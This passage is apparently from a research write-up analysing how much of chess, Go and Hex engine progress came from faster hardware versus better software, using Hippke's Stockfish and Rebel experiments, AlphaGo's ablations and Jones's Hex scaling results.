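Hippke also found that Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points from an eightfold increase in computation. That is half of the 379 points separating the two versions on the CCRL list, a public ranking based on games among many programs. But it is only 30 per cent of the 631 points separating them in the Stockfish project's own tests of new versions against old ones.

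This disagreement probably arises partly because closely related programs evaluate positions in similar ways. The stronger version can then find nearly everything its opponent finds, and a little more, so a small advantage brings more wins than it would against an unrelated program. The gain of up to 50 points that the Stockfish developers announced for version 16 also comes from games against the previous version. In their FAQ, the developers warn that ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, and that accurate measurements at this level usually take tens of thousands of games.

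Hippke's numbers are also hard to reconcile. An eightfold increase in computation, or three doublings, added 189 points. If Stockfish 3 draws level at 32 times the computation, the next two doublings must add the other 190 points of the CCRL difference. Returns from extra computation would then be growing, but almost every other experiment has shown diminishing returns. The mismatch probably comes from combining a direct match with ratings from a separate list.

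### Rebel 6 on a modern machine

Versions of one program from eight years apart cannot show what happened over 25 years, so Hippke looked for a program from the 1990s. The early versions of Fritz could not communicate with modern testing software, but Rebel 6 could, through an adaptor. The Rebel series was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005.

In a first overnight run, Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games, but the Elo formula gives no finite rating difference for a perfect score. Hippke then rented a server and ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13, with 128 megabytes of memory for each program and no opening books or tablebases. Rebel drew 18 games, all with White, and won none. The result corresponds to a difference of 941 Elo points, give or take 63.

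Hippke estimated Rebel's rating on the modern machine at 2689, based on Stockfish 13's rating of 3630 at comparable settings. In the 1990s, Rebel was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 274 points, or about 23 per cent, of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine.

This percentage is uncertain because the ratings of 3630 and 2415 come from different lists, calculated decades apart. If Rebel's old rating were equivalent to 2315 on the modern scale, the hardware gain would be 374 points and its share 28 per cent. If it were equivalent to 2515, the gain would be 174 points and the share 16 per cent. Even within a single list, rating gains can reflect both faster hardware and better software. Ratings on the Swedish list, which supplied Rebel's old rating, jumped in 2008, partly because its organisers changed their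 test computers, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

The increase in computation is uncertain too. Hippke put it at about 200-fold, from 90,000 positions per move to 17.5 million, and wondered why Rebel had gained so little from it. But at 1.5 million positions per second in each game and about 2.1 seconds per move, the server would have examined only about 3 million positions per move. If the figure of 90,000 for the Pentium is right, the increase was about 35-fold, and Rebel gained about 53 points per doubling instead of 36.

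In a separate test, Rebel searching 16 million nodes per move was about as strong as Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, a ratio of 800.

| Old program | Its budget | New program | Ratio for equal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz | 1995 championship hardware | Stockfish 8 | About 50 |
| Stockfish 3 | 10 million nodes per move | Stockfish 13 | About 27 |
| Rebel 6 | 16 million nodes per move | Stockfish 13 | About 800 |

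The ratio is much larger for Rebel on a modern budget than for Fritz on a 1995 budget. Adaptation would produce this difference, but Stockfish 13 is also a better program than Stockfish 8, and Rebel may have used extra nodes less effectively than Fritz would have.

Node counts also don't reflect how much work each node requires. Hippke converted Rebel's and Stockfish's budgets into seconds at the same speed, but Stockfish 13 runs a neural network in most of the positions it evaluates. If one of its nodes takes twice as long as one of Rebel's, the ratio in computation is 400. The slowdown would be larger on a real 1990s processor, which lacks the instructions that let modern processors run such networks quickly.

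Even within one program, a node can add less strength when several threads search the same position, because they duplicate some of one another's work. According to *Useful data*, a copy of a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, a search with 16 threads might need twice as many nodes as a single thread to play equally well. In another copied page, *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), Stockfish with eight threads beat a single thread by 327 points but lost by 66 to a single thread with eight times as much time. Having eight times as many cores therefore improves play less than having cores eight times as fast.

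Nobody appears to have measured how much computation Rebel would need to equal Stockfish 13. If each doubling of computation added 53 points, closing a 941-point gap would take about 18 doublings, or more than 200,000 times the computation. At 36 points per doubling, it would take about 26 doublings, or 70 million times the computation. These estimates are probably too low, because the gain per doubling falls as the amount of computation grows.

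### Diminishing returns from each doubling

Hippke compared Stockfish 8 with an earlier experiment on Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013. In that experiment, copies of Houdini played against copies with half as many nodes per move:

| Nodes per move | Gain from doubling, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
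| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

Doubling such a small node budget reveals short tactics that the program would otherwise miss. A program that searches millions of nodes has already found most of them, so the copies draw more often. In Hippke's own experiment, the gain for Stockfish 8 fell below 70 points per doubling at about a million nodes per move. It was 14 points at the highest budget, but that match had 100 games, too few to distinguish 14 points from zero.

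These results explain why chess programmers quote such different rules of thumb. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, JayRod collected values from 60 to 100 points for a doubling of processor time. Each may have been right for some program and time limit. In another thread, *Doubling of time control*, a contributor extrapolated results for the program Komodo and predicted that doubling would add no Elo at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, where every game between copies of Komodo would be a draw. A different program could still beat Komodo at that level.

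Newer versions of Stockfish still gain a great deal from extra time in very fast games. The eight-thread results imply that, starting from ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, eight times as much time for one thread is worth 393 points, or 131 per doubling. On the same page, a 1 per cent increase in speed is listed as worth 2.10 points in these games and 1.43 points in games six times as long. If those rates held for larger changes, a doubling would be worth about 146 points in the shorter games and 99 in the longer ones. Both figures come from games between copies of Stockfish, so they are probably too high for games against other programs.

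### Why "50 per cent software" has no fixed meaning

The share of a gain that researchers attribute to hardware rather than software depends on the rating level at which they measure it. Suppose a machine becomes eight times as fast and better software adds 300 points. For Houdini, the faster machine adds 820 points if the budget rises from 2,000 nodes to 16,000, but 287 points if it rises from 512,000 to 4,096,000. Hardware therefore accounts for 73 per cent of the total gain in the first case and 49 per cent in the second.

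The order of the upgrades matters too, as these invented ratings show:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2700 |
| New program | 2700 | 3300 |

If the owner buys the new machine first, the machine adds 300 points and the new program then adds 600. If the owner installs the new program first, the program adds 300 and the machine then adds 600. Hardware therefore accounts for either one third or two thirds of the same 900-point gain, depending on the order. Each upgrade adds 300 points on its own, and the remaining 300 require both. Those last 300 points come from software that works better on a bigger computer, so they belong to Christiano's third category, and any split between hardware and software alone has to assign them arbitrarily.

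Hardware's share of the gain also depended on the period in Hippke's results. It was about half over roughly ten years and about 22 per cent over 25 years. One reader suggested a simple formula in which hardware's share falls in this way. Suppose rating equals log(log C) + t, where C is the computing budget, t is time, and the second term represents better software. If the budget grows exponentially, so that C = eᵗ, the rating is log t + t. It rises at a rate of 1/t from hardware and 1 from software, so hardware's share of current progress is 1/(1 + t). This share is half when t is 1 and a quarter when t is 3, and it continues to fall. The formula omits the constants needed to convert t into years or the result into Elo points, but it shows that a percentage measured in one period need not apply to the next.

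Christiano drew the same lesson from Fritz. Modern software would have cut the computation a 1995 champion needed by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of much more than 1,000. By this measure, hardware progress was more important. But software looks far more important if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs can barely reach that level on any practical machine.

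Earlier estimates that gave a single share need the same qualification. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of the total improvement. For chess, AI Impacts reports a gain of about 50 Elo points per year over four decades, and its very noisy estimates are consistent with hardware supplying half of that gain.

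### The Bitter Lesson

The AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He wrote that building human knowledge into programs may bring progress at first, but it takes time that could go into general methods and tends to make it harder to use more computation. One of his examples was Kasparov's defeat by "massive, deep search", which dismayed researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess.

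Stockfish 8 could reach Kasparov's level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computation. In eight years, Stockfish's developers improved the program as much as giving it about 30 times the computation would have, while processors of a similar price became eight times as fast. These results contradict Hippke's reading of the essay, which was that faster computers contribute orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less.

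Sutton's argument holds up better as advice about which methods to develop. Rebel gained little from running on a modern computer, while modern programs can play far better on the same machine. The best programmers also replaced most of their handwritten evaluation rules with networks that learn from huge numbers of positions, as Sutton would recommend. But people still use their knowledge of chess to choose some of the networks' inputs, such as pairs of pawns in Stockfish.

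Michael Nielsen objected that Deep Blue was also a triumph of expert knowledge, and the 8,000 patterns on its chips support him. He accepted that later systems that learned to play from the rules alone supported Sutton, but questioned the word "ultimately" in Sutton's conclusion that general methods are ultimately the most effective. If a general method needs a thousand times the available computing power to catch up, a programmer who wants to win this year's championship may do better with specialised knowledge, depending on how soon that much computing power becomes available.

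*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) seems to offer stronger evidence for the importance of hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and measured computing power in positions examined per second. Across 31 observations, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. They attributed the other 12 per cent to influences such as algorithmic improvements that did not depend on computing power.

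Programs improved during the same years as machines, so the 88 per cent does not measure how much of the progress came from hardware. Suppose that a tenfold increase in speed by itself adds 100 points, that better software adds 20 points per year, and that speed grows by 0.14 powers of ten per year, the rate Thompson and his colleagues found. Speed would then take about seven years to increase tenfold, and software would add 143 points in that time. A graph of rating against speed would show a gain of 243 points per tenfold increase and an almost perfect fit, even though software supplied more than half the gain.

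Individual programs suggest that something like this happened. By the fitted line, a 35-fold increase in speed should add about 370 points and a 200-fold increase about 560, but Rebel gained about 274. Deep Fritz examined about a sixteenth as many positions per second as Deep Blue, which should have made it about 290 points weaker, yet it beat a world champion in 2006.

Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in rating with changes in computing power, which removes much of the shared trend. The estimate for chess fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variation in rating changes. They call this a demanding test because programmers may need time to make good use of new hardware. To support their causal interpretation, they also cite experiments in which more computation directly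 improves performance. Self-play experiments do show this for chess, but they measure what one program gains, whereas the 242 points also include changes from one program to the next. In their conclusion, they attribute the gains to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which include the adaptation Christiano describes.

### Newer engines and the cost of training

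Hippke's experiments are now five years old, and Stockfish has had six major releases since version 13. When the Stockfish developers released version 17, they said that a user upgrading from version 14 could analyse games at least six times as fast with roughly the same quality. This figure measures how much less computation the newer version needs to reach the same level, but the announcement does not describe the test behind it.

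The figure is hard to reconcile with the developers' announced rating gains. At 99 points per doubling, working six times as fast would be worth about 256 points. Versions 16 and 17 together gained at most 96 points over their predecessors, so version 15 would have had to contribute about 160. A simpler explanation is that a doubling adds far fewer points when the program already has plenty of time for analysis, so even a small rating gain is equivalent to a large increase in speed.

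*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a constant rate to convert Stockfish's rating gains into multiples of software efficiency. Its estimates jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted NNUE, a fast neural network that evaluates positions. A constant rate is convenient for comparing successive versions tested under similar conditions, but diminishing returns make it unreliable across decades. For Houdini, a 50-point gain is equivalent to about a sixth of a doubling in computing power at the smallest budgets and about two thirds of a doubling at the largest.

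The 2020 jump also makes it less clear what counts as software progress. Stockfish 13 uses NNUE, so its results against Stockfish 3 and Rebel partly reflect computation done before the games began. According to the Stockfish announcement, the developers of version 19 trained it on positions scored by a strong Leela network, so it also benefits from the computation used to train Leela. If we count only the computation used per move, the benefit of this earlier computation looks like better software.

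Stored analysis creates the same problem. For a year and a half before the release of Stockfish 17, hundreds of processor cores ran continuously to build ChessDB, an online database with more than 45 billion analysed positions. A player who consults it can find a strong opening move with almost no computation, but only because other computers have already analysed the position. Christiano wanted to exclude such aids, or measure them separately, because they can make human research look more productive than it was. Hippke excluded opening books and tablebases from the matches with Rebel, but could not exclude training without replacing Stockfish's evaluation function.

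The limited memory of old machines makes a fair test on them even harder. In *harware vs software advances*, Hull quotes another forum member, Uri Blass, who noted that some new programs use tables too large for old computers. The input lists of the original NNUE design alone contain more than 10 million numbers. Blass also noted that the test's result depends on the time limit.

In *The future of computer chess*, Thorsten Czub proposes a contest that would avoid these problems. A modern programmer would try to beat Mephisto Nigel Short, Ed Schröder's chess program from the 8-bit era. The programmer could use every idea discovered since then, but the new program would have to run on the old machine, with a 5 MHz processor, 64 kilobytes of storage for the program and 8 kilobytes of working memory.

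## Why did Go need a different method from chess?

Faster computers made chess programs stronger for decades. But they did almost nothing for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a record of public matches against people. Chess programmers used the extra speed to search deeper with alpha-beta, while Go programmers could not use it effectively. Minimax defines perfect play in both games, so the difference appears only when a search has to stop early.

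### Too many moves and nothing to count

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on empty points. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 plies (turns by one player) per game for Go, compared with about 35 legal moves and 80 plies for chess.

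With perfect move ordering and a limit of a billion leaves, alpha-beta can complete a ten-ply search in chess but only a six-ply search in Go. Each further ply multiplies the work by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go, so the same speedup also adds less depth in Go.

The number of possible moves explains only part of Go's difficulty. Alpha-beta programs were also weak on a 9×9 board, where the number is close to that of chess. That board offers 81 first moves and roughly one fewer with each stone played, so an 80-ply game averages about 40 options per turn. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, blame the difficulty of writing an evaluation function.

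A chess program can get a useful estimate of who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, all stones are alike and most of them stay on the board, so counting them helps little. A Go program has to judge which groups of stones will survive. A group is safe if it can enclose two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. If it can't, it is usually dead, even though its stones may stay on the board until the end. If a group of twelve stones turns out to be dead, its twelve points count for the opponent instead, which changes the margin by 24 points. Strong players often win by much less. AlphaGo, the program that Silver and colleagues describe, won one of its games against the European champion by 2.5 points.

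Whether a group can make two eyes may depend on a long sequence of moves, so a reliable evaluation function would need to run its own search. A chess program can keep searching until the position is quiet before evaluating it, because captures soon run out. A Go program can't rely on this, because the board can have several unsettled groups for much of the game.

### Random games as an evaluation function

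In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote Gobble, a program that played random games from the current position to the end and chose moves by their average results. He didn't have to define a safe group, because by the end of a random game the players have captured most of the dead stones and the score is easy to count. Gobble played at about beginner level on a 9×9 board.

More random games make the average more precise. If a move wins about half of them, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 0.5 after 10,000. But the average can be misleading. Suppose move A wins unless the opponent finds the only good reply out of 50, while move B wins 70 per cent of the time against any reply. Random opponents miss the good reply 98 per cent of the time, so the program chooses A. A machine a million times faster would measure the 98 per cent more precisely, but the program would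 still choose A.

Rémi Coulom addressed this problem in 2006 with Crazy Stone, a program that used an early form of Monte Carlo tree search. As the search plays more games through the good reply to move A, A's average falls towards its minimax value. Crazy Stone won the 9×9 tournament at that year's Computer Olympiad. Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and their colleagues soon built MoGo, which used the newly published UCT rule to choose moves in the tree and simple patterns to make the random games more sensible. In 2008 MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat the professional Kim Myungwan on the full board with a handicap of nine stones (free moves at the start).

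### Did the progress come from hardware or from tree search?

Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress includes experiments that varied the number of random games per move in three Monte Carlo programs. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as the number of games grew. In one experiment, a weak program called FatMan needed 1,024 games per move to match MoGo with 64, so at that level the better software needed one-sixteenth as many games.

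Grace also found that Go programs had improved by about one stone per year for three decades, needing one fewer handicap stone each year against the same opponent, and concluded that hardware could account for around half of this. Other figures suggest a smaller share. Processor power doubled about every two years, according to computer-go.info, which would add 50 Elo points per year. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur grade, or roughly one stone, with 230 points on the Go server KGS, so hardware would supply about 22 per cent of the progress. To supply half, the computing power available to Go programs would have had to double about every ten months, which is possible for the years when programmers moved from single computers to clusters.

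It is much less plausible before 2006. The figure of 100 points per doubling comes only from Monte Carlo programs. Older programs gained little from faster machines, but they still improved. In the Ing Challenge, a contest that ran until 2000, the best program received a large handicap against strong young players. The record fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not change for three years in another period. Better handwritten rules probably explain most of that progress.

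Tree search therefore mattered partly because it let Go programs benefit from faster hardware. With only a handful of random games per move, Crazy Stone would have judged positions very poorly, and a program full of handwritten Go knowledge would probably have beaten it. With thousands of games, tree search was stronger and continued to improve. This looks like a true crossover between methods, although the experiments Grace collected don't show how much computing power tree search needed to overtake handwritten knowledge. Between 1993 and 2006, processors became about 90 times as fast, or 6.5 doublings. A program like MoGo would have been at least 650 Elo points weaker on a 1993 machine, but anyone who had thought of tree search then could have used it on small boards.

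### How AlphaGo combined networks with search

By 2014 researchers could train neural networks to recognise promising moves. Maddison and colleagues trained a twelve-layer network on professional games, and it predicted the expert's move in 55 per cent of positions. Without any search, it beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97 per cent of games. It also matched a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move.

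DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, used networks of this kind in AlphaGo. It trained the parts in four steps:

1. A *policy network* with thirteen layers learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions. It gave each legal move a probability and predicted the human's choice correctly 57 per cent of the time.
2. A much simpler policy learned the same task for use in fast simulated games, or *rollouts*. It was right only 24 per cent of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds.
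3. A copy of the policy network played earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to win more often. It beat the original in over 80 per cent of games.
4. A *value network* learned to predict the winner of games that the improved policy network played against itself.

When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the results, because each game contained hundreds of very similar positions with the same winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games and took a single position from each, which made the errors nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by the finished network was almost as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the improved policy network, but took 15,000 times less computation.

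During a game, AlphaGo runs Monte Carlo tree search. From each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c·P(s, a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

As in UCT, Q is the average result so far, N counts visits and c is a constant. Results run from −1 to 1, and P is the probability from the policy network. Here is an invented position with 100 visits and c = 1:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
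|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The program visits A again. UCT would have to try D and every other untried move before returning to A. With AlphaGo's rule, if the averages stay the same, D gets its first visit only after about 11,000 visits to the position. The policy network reduces 250 moves to a few when the budget is small, and its influence fades as the budget grows.

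When the search reaches a new position s, AlphaGo combines two estimates:

V(s) = (1 − λ)·v(s) + λ·z.

Here v(s) comes from the value network and z is the result of one rollout. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. After the search, AlphaGo plays the most visited move.

The weaker policy network worked better in the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas a network trained to win concentrates on a single best move. A search needs some variety to be able to correct the network's initial choice.

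### What each part was worth

DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, all on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, or GPUs, which run neural networks quickly:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| With a simpler policy in place of the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |
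| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1929 |

Each part added several hundred points to the other two. Even without rollouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every earlier program in the test, so the value network had solved the problem that alpha-beta programmers could not. The rollouts still helped, probably because they made different mistakes. The network evaluated a position from the pattern of stones, while the rollouts played out the local fights, though not very well.

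The full single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones and won 77 per cent of the time. A second experiment varied the hardware at two seconds per move:

| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, probably because a single GPU could not evaluate positions fast enough to keep up with the search. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278 points, or about 54 per doubling.

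The version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 4 games to 1.

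### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced the following year, began with random play and learned only from games against itself. It used no rollouts, and a single network supplied both the move probabilities and the value. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

DeepMind rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5185 with search and at 3055 when its network simply chose the move it gave the highest probability. Search added 2,130 points, even though the network was far better than the first AlphaGo's. Without search, the network was still only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3144.

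The next program, AlphaZero, used almost the same method for Go, chess and shogi. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish at tournament speed. It ran on specialised chips that could do far more arithmetic than Stockfish's processors, so examining a thousandth as many positions does not mean that it used a thousandth of the computation.

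Go needed a method other than alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluation, but the method that worked for Go also worked for chess in AlphaZero. Chess is easier for a programmer because counting pieces and searching several plies is enough to produce a decent player.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Computers took much longer to master Go than chess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI took over 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman play, which it reached in 2017. Many people nevertheless described AlphaGo's victory over Fan as a sudden leap that came at least a decade earlier than expected.

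The day before the match with Lee began, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's improvement over earlier programs looks smaller after adjusting for resources. Most earlier Go programs came from individuals, pairs or small university groups, while 15 to 20 people at DeepMind worked on AlphaGo. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs. He added that AlphaGo with one GPU would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program.

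DeepMind's measurements weaken the argument from hardware. The one-GPU version was 252 points above Crazy Stone, which is about one amateur grade and an expected score of 81 per cent. With two GPUs, which any small team could easily have obtained, the lead was 809 points, or about three and a half grades. The huge cluster added about 400 more points, a useful gain but less than half of its total lead.

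Brundage is more persuasive about the rival programs. Researchers outside DeepMind were also combining neural networks with tree search, and progress was speeding up before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) describes darkforest, which Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu built at Facebook. Its best version reached 5 dan on KGS, having improved by two or three grades in a few months. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* suggested that humans might soon lose their lead in another game. DeepMind's tournament did not include these new versions, so it overstates AlphaGo's lead over the best programs of early 2016.

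Some of the apparent suddenness also came from secrecy. DeepMind published a network that played without search in December 2014, then published no AlphaGo results until January 2016. Course notes from the University of Alberta list the October 2015 match with Fan as secret. The ratings of AlphaGo versions with parts missing suggest that if DeepMind had released each stage, outsiders would have seen programs rated about 1500, 2100 and 2400 before the one rated 2890.

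The record against people gives another way to test the trend. The maintainer of computer-go.info puts all players on one scale by counting a professional grade as a third of a stone, a nine-dan professional as the equal of a nine-dan amateur, and a handicap of n stones as n − ½ grades. On that scale:

| Date | Program's victory | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Zen against Masaki Takemiya (9 dan), four stones | About 5.5 dan |
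| March 2014 | Crazy Stone against Norimoto Yoda (9 dan), four stones | About 5.5 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo against Fan Hui (2 dan), no handicap | At least 6.7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol (9 dan), no handicap | At least 9 dan |

Improving at one stone per year, a program rated 5.5 dan in 2012 would have reached 9.5 dan by March 2016. AlphaGo was therefore roughly on the long-term trend, but this took a gain of at least three and a half grades in two years, after a period of little progress. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off.

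These comparisons are rough. Two entries are single games, and the scale rates Takemiya, who was 61, equal to Lee. The hardware also ranged from two-core laptops at one 2014 event to the cluster used against Fan.

Progress after the match with Fan fits the old trend less well. DeepMind's ratings rose from 3144 for the version that beat Fan to 3739 for the one that beat Lee, 4858 for the version that won 60 online games against professionals in early 2017, and 5185 for AlphaGo Zero. That is about 2,000 points in two years, whereas the old trend of one stone per year would have added about 460. Games between related programs probably exaggerate the gain, but it came while the hardware used during play shrank from 176 GPUs to a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips. Brundage could not have known these results, which suggest that AlphaGo changed the rate of progress and that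 more computing power per move was not the cause. DeepMind did use much more computing power for training, since AlphaGo Zero learned from about 29 million games against itself.

This change did not require new techniques. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* argues that AlphaGo's algorithms contain no genuinely novel insights, and that it combined familiar networks and learning techniques with superb engineering on fairly standard hardware. The article cites the 8-GPU machine, which was only 250 points weaker than the one that beat Fan. Value networks for Go existed before AlphaGo, but they played weakly and only on small boards. A familiar technique can still produce a large gain when it first becomes accurate enough to replace what programs used before.

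### Could alpha-beta match AlphaGo with enough hardware?

Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, about a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, relays an argument by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, that growth in computing power explains more of AI's progress than human research does. Vanessa Kosoy asked sceptically whether he therefore believed that alpha-beta could match AlphaGo "given some not-crazy advantage in compute". She meant this as an obvious test that his view might fail, though readers can easily mistake the exchange for a claim that alpha-beta would match AlphaGo on a faster machine.

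Mark Xu replied that more computation helps each algorithm over a certain range of computing budgets, after which returns diminish steeply. He suggested that within the small range that suits an old algorithm, switching to a new one may help only about as much as ten times more computation would. He used AlphaGo and alpha-beta as his example but added, "I have no idea if this is true", and nobody in the exchange claimed to have evidence about Go.

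Alpha-beta would play Go perfectly with unlimited computation, but that guarantee has no practical value. Even with ideal move ordering, searching a 150-ply game to the end with 250 moves per position would mean examining about 10¹⁸⁰ leaves. The useful question is how much extra computation alpha-beta would need to match the method used for Go.

GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before Monte Carlo tree search, gives a rough starting point. DeepMind rated it at 431, 2,459 points below single-machine AlphaGo. If each doubling of computation added 100 points, as it did for Monte Carlo programs, GnuGo would need about 25 million times the computation to match AlphaGo. But searching one ply deeper with alpha-beta in Go takes about four doublings. If a ply were worth 200 points, as it was in early chess experiments, each doubling would add only 50, and GnuGo would need several hundred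 trillion times the computation. Both estimates assume the gains never shrink. The experience of 2000 to 2006 suggests they were close to zero from the start, so the answer to Kosoy's question is almost certainly no.

Xu's general picture fits that experience, but his example fits it badly. More computing power was no longer helping the older Go programs much, as his picture predicts. However, AlphaGo's policy network needed only about 3 milliseconds to choose a move without search, and it was rated 1,086 points higher than GnuGo, which could use up to 5 seconds. The network ran on different hardware, but the old method had no advantage even with this little computing time. It would win only on a machine too slow to run the network, or in a comparison that also counted AlphaGo's training, which used 50 GPUs for about a month.

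These results count against alpha-beta with a handwritten evaluation function, but alpha-beta could use AlphaGo's networks instead. With 10,000 evaluations, it can complete only a two-ply search if it considers all 250 moves in each position. If it considers only the policy network's top five moves, a ten-ply search takes 6,249 evaluations in the best case, so the number of moves no longer rules out alpha-beta. The remaining problem is that one badly misjudged position can decide the result of a minimax search like alpha-beta. DeepMind suggested that some of these errors cancel in Monte Carlo tree search because it averages evaluations, which may help explain why AlphaZero succeeded with a slow but powerful network.

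## Can a better evaluation replace search?

AlphaGo's policy network was far stronger than GnuGo, even when it chose moves without search. A program with a perfect evaluation function would never need to look more than one ply ahead. It would evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that left the opponent worst off. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so the program could find a perfect move with about 30 evaluations. A perfect policy network would need to run only once per move, because it would choose the move directly.

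### The cost of a perfect evaluation

Exhaustive search and a complete tablebase would both give perfect evaluations in chess. The search needs little memory but far too much time. Looking up a position in the tablebase would be fast, but storing one of three possible results for each of about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions would take roughly 10⁴⁴ bytes.

A neural network is a compromise between the two. Training it takes a lot of computation before the game, but the trained network fits in ordinary memory and takes about the same time to evaluate any position. However, it makes errors, and the chance of at least one grows with every move. If a program has a 1 per cent chance of throwing away a win or a draw on each move, it will avoid doing so for a whole 40-move game about 67 per cent of the time. To raise this to 96 per cent, it has to make such mistakes a tenth as often.

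Even with exact values, a program might make no progress in a won position if several moves keep the win and it chooses among them at random. The fifty-move rule solves this problem if the evaluation takes the move count into account, because near the limit only moves that make progress still keep the win.

### Trading training for search in Hex

Measuring how far training can replace search is easier in a game small enough for perfect play to serve as a reference. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero, and weaker players have negative ratings.

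Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of these networks during training and played 1,024 games between each pair that used the same board. The best networks scored about even with the Hex program MoHex over 128 games. On the 9×9 board, the fastest training run reached a rating of −50, an expected score of 43 per cent against perfect play, in about three hours on one graphics card.

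For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with each amount of training computation. The curves had the same shape on every board. At first, extra training made no difference. Then each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points, until the curve levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

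Jones noticed that a network with twice as much training computation as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games. This resembles a contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. The resemblance is only approximate. A slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation implies a score of 70 per cent with twice the computation, compared with 67 per cent in the contest. With ten times the computation, the figures are 95 and 91 per cent.

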